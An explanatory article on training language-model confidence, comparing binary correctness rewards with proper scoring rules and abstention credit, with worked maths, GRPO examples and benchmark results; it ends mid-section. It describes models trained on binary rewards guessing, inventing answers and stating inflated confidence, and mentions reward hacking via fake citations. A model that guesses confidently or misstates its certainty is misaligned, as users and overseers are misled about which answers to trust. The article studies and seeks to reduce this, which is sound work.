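# Proper scoring rules versus binary correctness rewards for training language model confidence

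## What does it mean to score a model's confidence?

A proper scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened, and no stated probability scores better on average than the true one. Meteorologists have graded rain forecasts this way since 1950. A binary correctness reward is much coarser, giving a language model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, whether a wrong answer or "I don't know".

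When Damani, Puri and colleagues published *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), almost every successful effort to train models to reason before answering had used a binary reward, which does not depend on the model's confidence. A model that guesses correctly gets the same reward of 1 as a model that works out the correct answer. A reader would like to know which the model did in order to decide whether to check the answer. Scoring rules are the obvious candidate for supplying this information, and the question is whether they work as well for training a language model as they do for weather forecasters.

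### The number, the belief and the record

A user asks a model for the date of an obscure treaty, and the model answers "1842" and adds "confidence: 0.8". This example involves at least three probabilities, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same.

The 0.8 is the *stated confidence*, written c, which the model generates as text like the rest of its reply. The model's *credence* is the probability it assigns to 1842 being correct, whether or not it writes that down. The two can differ, as they do when a salesman who is 60% sure tells a customer 90%. *Accuracy and Coherence* (Joyce, 2009), a philosophical study of degrees of belief, scores credences rather than public reports of them. It adds that believers do not choose their credences to get a good score, as a forecaster whose pay is at stake might choose a forecast. A model in training is much closer to the forecaster, because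 its reward is computed from the stated confidence and not from the credence.

The *success probability*, p, is how often answers of this kind are correct, given the evidence available to the model. It has to be a frequency over a kind of answer because any single answer is either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues note that uncertainty remains only for a predictor that lacks information or computation. If 55 of every 100 answers that the model reaches on evidence this weak are right, p is 0.55 and the stated 0.8 is too high.

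Damani and colleagues tried measuring a model's confidence from its token probabilities instead of from a number it states. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, and they averaged these probabilities over the tokens of the final answer. The averages were far too high. The model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so by the time it writes the answer, it assigns those tokens probabilities close to 1 even when the answer is doubtful.

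### How the reward reaches the model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a reward, and an algorithm makes responses with high rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses questions whose answers a program can check, usually with the binary correctness reward. Damani and colleagues ran their experiments with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

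In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and a program gives each response a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each response gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. This is +1.73 for the two correct responses and −0.58 for the other six. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers it for the tokens in the others. Other terms in the formula limit the size of each update and keep the model close to a reference version. Older methods got the baseline from a separate "critic" model, typically as large as the model being trained. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes estimating it from the group's scores instead.

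If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Similarly, the binary reward gives two correct responses in the same group the same advantage, even if one ends in "confidence: 0.95" and the other in "confidence: 0.3". Comparing them can teach the model which confidence is better only if the reward depends on the stated confidence.

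### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if a fraction c of the answers it gives with confidence c are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it marks 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten bins), find the gap between the average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model gets 35 of 50 answers right at confidence 0.9 and 30 of 50 right at confidence 0.6, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.10.

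A model can easily be calibrated without its confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If it reports 60% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right, its ECE is zero. But a reader with time to check 40 answers can't use those scores to choose which 40, and a reader who already knows the model's overall accuracy learns nothing more from them.

This model lacks *discrimination*, the ability of its confidence to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The all-60% model gets 0.5. Suppose another model also gets 60 of 100 right, but says 0.9 on half of the questions (45 of 50 correct) and 0.3 on the other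 half (15 of 50 correct). Its ECE is also zero, but its AUROC is 0.81, and readers can use its confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

AUROC has the opposite weakness because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If the second model wrote 1.0 in place of 0.9 and 0.7 in place of 0.3, its AUROC would still be 0.81, but the model would be badly overconfident.

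### Rules that favour the true probability

Weather forecasters faced the problem of grading probabilities long before language models existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems gave forecasters a reason to forecast something other than what they expected, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". He proposed penalising the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. On ten actual forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the penalty was 0.19, against 0.42 for always forecasting the base rate of 30%. (Brier summed the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double the modern ones.) Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, described scoring systems under which a student maximises the expected score if and only if the student reports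 honest degrees of belief. They also covered tests in which the student has to supply the answer, as a language model does. According to Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, researchers in Japan, Europe and the United States had independently developed procedures with this property. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general concept, in 1956. Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities then made scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

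In the case of a single answer, a scoring rule S takes the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and returns a number. When the success probability is p, the expected score for stating c is

p · S(c, 1) + (1 − p) · S(c, 0).

The rule is *proper* if no value of c gives a higher expected score than c = p, and *strictly proper* if every other value gives a lower one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. Much of the newer literature flips the sign and treats them as penalties, which makes no substantive difference but confuses readers who move between papers.

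A scoring rule can be proper without being strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of the zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens and 0 otherwise. When p is 0.7, the average score is 0.7 whether the forecaster states 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. No report scores higher on average than the true probability, but a large exaggeration scores just as well.

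Written as a reward, the Brier score is −(outcome − c)². Its expected value is

−[p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = −(p − 2pc + c²) = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain c, and (c − p)² is zero only at c = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened: ln c if the answer is correct, ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. Its expected value and the slope of that value in c are

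p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), with slope p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c).

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the slope is positive while c is below p, zero at p and negative above it, so the single best report is again the true one. (If p is 0 or 1, the best report is that endpoint.)

Scoring confidence by absolute error, −|outcome − c|, rewards exaggeration. The expected score is −p + (2p − 1)c, a straight line in c, so unless p is exactly 1/2 it is highest at one end. Anyone more than 50% sure does best to say 1, and anyone less than 50% sure does best to say 0. Joyce illustrates the problem with a fair die. A sensible person gives probability 5/6 to each of the six statements "this face will not come up", but should expect a better absolute-error score from being certain of all six, although one of them must be false. For yes-or-no outcomes, this rule is the same, up to a constant, as the linear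 score, which Gneiting and Raftery reject "despite its intuitive appeal".

With p = 0.7, the expected scores under the three rules are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | **−0.21** | **−0.61** | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | **−0.30** |

If a model's true probability of being correct is p = 0.7, the Brier score gives reports of 0.5 and 0.9 the same expected penalty, since both miss by 0.2. The log score penalizes the overstatement more, and a single wrong answer at confidence 1 receives an infinite penalty. Joyce observes that the square is the only power of the absolute error for which the best report equals p for every p. At p = 0.7, the best report is about 0.84 when the error is raised to the power 1.5 and about 0.60 when it is cubed.

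These results apply to models as well as students, with one change. A student can calculate the expected score only from their own credence. Training averages the score over actual outcomes, so the scoring rule pushes the model's stated confidence toward its probability of success, even when that differs from the model's credence.

### What the Brier score adds together

The formula for the expected Brier score already holds the two qualities that ECE and AUROC measure separately. Group the answers by stated confidence, and let p be the share correct in each group. The average penalty (the Brier score without its minus sign) is then the average of (c − p)², which measures miscalibration, plus the average of p(1 − p), which is small when each group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Joyce credits this split to work by Murphy in 1973 and calls the parts the calibration and discrimination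 indexes. Lower is better for both. The invented models from before, each with 60 of 100 answers correct, come out like this:

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Calibration part | Discrimination part | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 on the easier half, 0.3 on the harder half | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 on the easier half, 0.7 on the harder half | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.085 | 0.15 | 0.235 |

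The top and bottom rows have nearly the same Brier penalty for opposite reasons. Relabelling the overconfident model's confidences (1.0 as 0.9, and 0.7 as 0.3) would fix them, but no relabelling can help the model that always outputs 0.6. The Brier score alone does not distinguish these two cases.

Real measurements show the same pattern. Damani and colleagues used the binary reward to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. The model got 63.0% right. Its answer-token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but their ECE was 0.36. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, had an ECE of only 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. The probe's Brier penalty was also lower, at 0.24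 compared with 0.36 for the answer-token probabilities. That comparison makes the probe look more informative than it is, because assigning every answer a confidence of 0.63 would have scored 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23.

The Brier and log scores are two members of an infinite family. Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version of a theorem of Savage's, by which any strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1 (with a derivative, to keep things simple) yields a strictly proper rule:

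S(c, 1) = G(c) + (1 − c)G′(c) and S(c, 0) = G(c) − cG′(c).

For a fixed report c, the expected score is a straight line in p, tangent to the curve G at p = c. Because G is strictly convex, it lies above this line everywhere else, so the best report is c = p. Setting G(c) = −c(1 − c) gives the Brier score. All these rules have the same best report, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The choice of rule therefore matters for a model in training, which is an imperfect forecaster.

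### What a reward can act on

The binary correctness reward depends only on the model's answer. A reward can also depend on whether the model answers at all, if it gives some credit for "I don't know". And it can depend on the model's stated confidence through a scoring rule, as when Damani and colleagues add the Brier score to the correctness reward.

Brier's forecasters could not affect whether it rained, so the probability of rain, p, did not depend on their forecasts. A language model does affect p, the probability that its answer is correct, because it chooses the answer and can decline to give one. Once the answer is fixed, a proper scoring rule guarantees that reporting p maximizes the expected score, but this guarantee does not cover the choice of answer.

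## Why does rewarding only correct answers teach a model to guess?

Because the binary correctness reward pays nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", any answer with some chance of being right earns more on average than declining. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, knows the answers to 60, and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It can guess on those 40 or decline them, with these expected results:

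| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors are free | Score if each error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 64 | 36 | 0 | **64** | 28 |
| Decline | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | **60** |

When errors carry no penalty, guessing gains 4 points but mixes 36 wrong answers in with the right ones. A penalty of one ninth of a point per error cancels that gain, and any larger penalty makes guessing score worse than not guessing.

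Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that when a grader gives each response 1 or 0 and every abstention 0, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining. They assume a finite set of plausible responses, at least one of which is correct, so whatever the test-taker believes, some response must have a nonzero chance of scoring 1. The result holds even for someone who knows nothing about the question, since a guess at a birthday has a one-in-365 chance of scoring 1, while abstaining always scores 0. The preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), adds that web search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question.

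This argument is about tests, which affect training indirectly because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their effect on test scores. In RLVR the connection is more direct, since the same scoring is the reward. Under GRPO, an abstention earns the lowest possible reward, so its advantage can never be positive. If seven of eight responses say "I don't know" and the eighth is a lucky guess, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. Even if each guess has only a 10% chance of being right, at least one of eight guesses is right 57% of the time. Training discourages wrong guesses as strongly as abstentions, but it sometimes reinforces a guess and never reinforces an abstention.

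### Why there are errors to correct

Kalai and colleagues trace many wrong answers to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They show that a model trained on text with no errors would still make things up.

The clearest case is a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday. The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. An estimator dating back to Alan Turing uses this share to predict how much of the next sample will be new. If one-off birthdays make up 20% of the birthday examples, then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen and cannot work out. A pretrained model imitates its training text, so it says "I don't know" about as often as the text does, whether or not it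 has the fact, and adding more abstentions to the text would not solve this.

The theorem covers a simplified setting with one correct answer per question. With singleton rate s, N training examples and at least E possible wrong answers to each question, it states that with probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration in the probabilities the model assigns to whole responses, not in any confidence it states. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 0.20, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the two correction terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the model errs at least about 18% of the time.

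A finished product can avoid inventing answers despite the bound. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator and programmed to respond "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent an answer. Singletons are also not the only cause of invented answers. Published books and articles usually appear many times in training text, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

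### What the benchmarks reward

Later stages of training can remove many of these errors, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions written by experts in many fields). In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. An invented answer can therefore score higher than an admission of ignorance there too.

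Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but it gave a reasonable picture of what developers advertised. At least one headline ranking has since changed. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on factual questions and 5% to avoiding wrong answers on the questions a model fails to get right. Even with the larger weight on accuracy, the guessing model in the example above would earn 6.4 of those 15 points, while the declining model would earn 11.

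An accuracy score can leave out a lot about a model's performance, as Kalai and colleagues showed by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, despite making nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. Its lead did not come from greater knowledge. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's non-answers fell by about 62 percentage points and its correct answers rose by about 6, so roughly one in eleven of its extra answers was right, close to the 10% in the invented example.

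### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer carries no penalty. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. In December 2026 the leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with a net score of 67. The top score rose even though the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores.

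The test also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, with refusals and partial answers making up the rest. The published figures for three successive Claude models imply the following breakdown, in percent except for the net score:

| Model and test version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score | Hallucination rate |
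|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (original) | 65.4 | 22.0 | 12.6 | 43 | 63.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (original) | 67.2 | 23.8 | 9.0 | 43 | 72.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | about 57 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than other Claude models and that its gains and losses cancelled out. Its right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points compared with Fable 5. If a wrong answer loses one point, extra answers that are right half the time don't raise the score, whereas a plain accuracy score would have shown an improvement. Anthropic similarly reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

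Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. This means that when GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one, while GPT-6 Astra did so about half the time.

The lowest hallucination rate on the current test is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A low rate is not impressive by itself, because a model can get one by declining almost every question, and a tiny model called LFM3-1.7B comes third with 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon does not seem to have got its rate that way. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) lists it among the models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, which would mean that it answers at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2 gives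 about five times as many wrong answers but still has the higher net score, because it also gets more right. If each error carried a nine-point penalty and neither model changed its behaviour, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 24, so which model is more reliable depends on how serious a mistake is.

Hallucination rates from different tests are hardly comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then listed 2% later the same day. Both are far below the 51% on AA-Omniscience.

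### Guessing and overconfidence are different problems

The binary correctness reward affects whether a model answers, but it has no comparable effect on the confidence the model states. An answer with success probability p earns p on average whatever confidence c the model states, so the reward is a proper scoring rule for c but not a strictly proper one.

People often merge these two points. The incentive to guess explains why a model offers a date for an obscure treaty when it could have declined. It does not explain why the model adds "confidence: 0.8" when 0.1 would be accurate. A model could guess at every question, label each guess honestly and lose no reward at all. The preprint says that under binary grading "an overconfident 'best guess' is optimal", but if the grader looks only at the answer, a best guess with an honest label does exactly as well. (A grader that marks hedged answers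 wrong is another matter, since it does penalise low confidence.)

So overconfidence after RLVR needs a further explanation. Part of it may be that RLVR lacks pretraining's pressure towards calibration. The usual pretraining objective is the log score applied to the next token, which is strictly proper, so a model that minimises this loss tends towards calibrated token probabilities. The binary reward has no comparable effect, so if something else raises the model's confidence, the reward will not correct it.

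Rewarding only correct answers can itself make token probabilities overconfident. Suppose a model is 60% sure of option A and 40% sure of option B on a multiple-choice question. If it picks each option with those probabilities, it is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always picks A, it is right 60% of the time. Training therefore moves the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. This makes token probabilities a poor measure of confidence, but it does not directly change the confidence level that a model states in writing.

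Other training stages can affect that number. The review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that people prefer. People often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the reward model learns to score confident, fluent answers higher. The reinforcement learning algorithm may also add its own bias, even when the reward doesn't depend on c.

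### Does reinforcement learning make calibration worse?

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which the preprint reprints. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were correct, but afterwards the match was clearly worse. The charts are weaker evidence about RLVR than they appear, because GPT-4's training relied on human feedback and because they show token probabilities, which can become less calibrated for the reason just given even if stated confidence does not change.

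In 2025, Damani and colleagues found that training with a binary correctness reward hurt calibration, while adding a Brier score to the reward improved it. Their main experiments used a small model, so they don't show how large the effect is in a frontier model.

Frontier models have been overconfident. Kalai and colleagues note that most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, at a time when every reported accuracy was below 30%. In their own tests with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four frontier models scored below the zero they would have earned by declining every question. These results cannot show which stage of training was responsible. Finding that out would require measuring the same model before and after RLVR, and reporting its stated confidence and token probabilities separately.

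### Is grading really the cause?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) is the most direct published attack on the incentive explanation. It argues that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, will invent answers however they are rewarded. A transformer always produces a next token, so in Ackermann and Emanuilov's view it never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. They argue that it learns which words occur together and has no access to the facts. On their account, a high token probability reflects how common a pattern is, so the model cannot use it to detect that it lacks knowledge. They propose a "Licensing Oracle", an external system that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails.

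The first step of this argument is weak. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it as a pattern. The disagreement is over whether the model can learn to produce it in the right places. To do that, it needs only an internal signal that correlates with being right, such as the answer-token probabilities that Damani and colleagues measured, which had an AUROC of 0.72. So how common a pattern is does give some evidence of whether it is true. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) proposes an internal mechanism, based on ten open models, that leads a model to answer instead of abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers.

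Ackermann and Emanuilov make a stronger case about the limits of incentives. An AUROC of 0.72 is far from 1, and a model that cannot reliably separate its good answers from its bad ones will withhold many good ones when it abstains. Their oracle avoids this problem only for claims that its store of facts covers. The oracle is also quite similar to the database that the preprint describes as proof that invented answers are avoidable. The two sides therefore disagree less about what would work than about whether to call the remaining problem one of incentives.

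*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a narrower criticism that is harder to answer, which is that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, without separating them experimentally. The 2026 study compares questions about obscure but real material with questions that have no answer. The model's ability to retrieve an answer is about equally poor in both cases, but the honest reply is different, so experimenters can look for the effect of incentives. The fall in GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing without losing accuracy, but it does not separate the two causes either, because a change of reward is only one possible cause of the fall.

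The preprint also lists causes of error unrelated to grading: mistakes in the training text, computationally intractable questions, and questions unlike anything in the training data. These causes do not undermine the argument that an unsure model gains by answering anyway, because that argument does not depend on why the model is unsure. But the argument does not establish how much of the total error rate would disappear under different grading.

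Developers also have a commercial reason to be wary of abstention, because a model that often declines to answer is less useful. Kalai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, and right answers from 71% to 61%. Giving up 10 right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. That is obviously the case when someone is checking the load limit of a lift, but it may not be when they are brainstorming band names.

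Users rarely say which of these situations they are in. Kalai and colleagues propose that the question include the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust, but they concede that real prompts seldom include a confidence threshold. In its published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how much better each is than the next. Even a model that responded perfectly to stated penalties would need a default for questions without one.

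## How much credit should "I don't know" earn, and do models respond to it?

The amount of credit a grader gives for "I don't know" determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and an abstention scores t, between 0 and 1. An answer with success probability p scores p on average and abstaining scores t, so answering has the higher average score exactly when p is greater than t. If abstaining earns no credit, any chance of being right justifies a guess, as under the binary correctness reward. With t = 0.75, a model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

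Penalizing errors has the same effect as giving credit for abstaining. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This rescaling doesn't change which choice has the higher average score. An abstention credit of t is therefore equivalent to an error penalty of L = t/(1 − t) with abstention scored at zero, and conversely t = L/(1 + L).

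| Abstention credit t | Equivalent error penalty L | Average score for answering at p = 0.8, if abstaining scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

An answer that is right 80% of the time is worth giving at the first three settings but not at the fourth, where one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones.

Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, a practice called negative marking. On a five-option multiple-choice paper that takes off a quarter of a point per error, the penalty L is 0.25 and the threshold t is 0.2, which is also the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing then gains nothing on average, but a candidate who can rule out one option should still guess. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the rule for machines to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition systems that can reject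 an input instead of classifying it. The best policy is to classify only when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections.

Under abstention credit, a model that responds perfectly to t = 0.75 reveals only whether its credence is above or below 0.75. A reader cannot tell an answer held at 0.76 from one held at 0.99, though if the credences are accurate, the first is wrong about one time in four and the second one time in a hundred. When the model abstains, the reader also loses its best guess, which might have been right 70% of the time. Repeating the question at several thresholds narrows the range (a model that answers at 0.75 and abstains at 0.9 has a credence between the two), and averaging the scores over all thresholds produces a scoring rule for the probability itself.

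### Training with a fixed penalty

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so L is 1 and t is 0.5.

The three-way reward changes what GRPO can learn from a group of responses. If four of eight responses are wrong and the other four say "I don't know", the model learns nothing under the binary reward, but under the three-way reward each abstention gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. When the group also contains correct answers, an abstention beats the group's average only if wrong answers outnumber correct ones. For any penalty L, GRPO reinforces abstention when the share of attempted answers that are correct is below L/(1 + L), the same threshold that the reward implies on paper.

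Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. With retrieved documents to read, the Llama model trained with the three-way reward averaged 44.4% correct and 18.8% wrong across the four sets, and declined the rest. The same model trained with a binary reward got 52.2% correct and 47.7% wrong, and hardly ever declined. Per hundred questions, the three-way reward led to about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones. This is better overall if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. The abstentions were also largely appropriate. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward declined 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong nearly every time.

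They also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG, keeping the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1. If a correct answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and an abstention earns g, the threshold is (g + b)/(a + b), so their three settings correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The outcomes below are percentages of all questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score if L = 1 | Score if L = 3 |
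|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | **37.2** | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | **3.1** |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward strikes the best balance. But they measure success as correct minus wrong answers, which is the score for L = 1, the same value the neutral reward trains for. If each error lost three points, the model with the positive reward would score highest. Training moved behaviour slightly in the right direction, and the models were right on 68%, 74% and 76%, respectively, of the questions they chose to answer.

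Wei and colleagues also tried a refinement that did not help. They identified questions that the model had failed in all 256 of its earlier attempts, and gave it a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. The average score (correct minus wrong) fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They suspect that the list of questions went out of date as the model changed during training.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, went further and trained a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their main experiments used 80,000 logic puzzles in which the solver must work out which of five to seven characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. They trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on these puzzles with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

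When errors carried no penalty, the model answered wrongly about 15% of the time and almost never declined. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether. The model with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps but only 10% by step 300, while still declining over 95% of the hard ones. This recovery indicates that it had not simply forgotten how to solve the puzzles.

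Logic puzzles have an unusually clean split between easy and hard. On competition mathematics problems, with a larger model (Qwen3.5-4B), the separation was softer. The published percentages imply the following scores:

| Training penalty | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score if L = 1 | Score if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | about 6 | **81.4** | 25.1 |
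| 10 | 62.9 | 2.75 | 34.4 | 60.1 | **35.4** |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and lost only one right answer per hundred problems. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 avoided another 3.5 wrong answers but lost another 25 right ones, which is worthwhile only if an error loses more than about 7 points. No model was best at every penalty. On these problems, the model trained for a given penalty beat the others at three of the five penalties tested.

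Several such models can be combined in a cascade, where each problem goes to the most cautious model first and moves to the next if that model declines to answer. A cascade of the models with penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1 got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong, using an average of 1.5 queries per problem. It was about as accurate as the model trained without a penalty and made 40% fewer errors. But the model with a penalty of 1 was only slightly less accurate on its own, and it made slightly fewer errors than the cascade.

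Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their models with one trained to state its confidence, following Damani and colleagues. After training, they counted that model as answering only when its confidence exceeded L/(1 + L), and as abstaining otherwise. The two approaches tied when errors carried no penalty, and the models trained to abstain did better whenever errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was high. The disadvantage of training with a fixed penalty is that each model learns only one tolerance for risk. Mohamadi and colleagues had little success training one model to adapt to the penalty given in the prompt, although He, He and colleagues (2026) report success in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*.

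### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Putting the scoring in the question would take much less work than training the model. Kalai and colleagues call this an *open rubric*. Their version includes both the credit for abstaining and the probability below which the model should abstain, so the model doesn't need to derive the threshold.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on four frontier models with SimpleQA, at credits of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four models abstained more as the credit rose. They also responded to some extent when the prompt ruled out abstaining, with Claude Opus 4.5 raising its accuracy from 37% to 46%. The next table gives their average scores for L = 1 with and without the stated rubric, and with and without a consistency check that requires two answers to agree.

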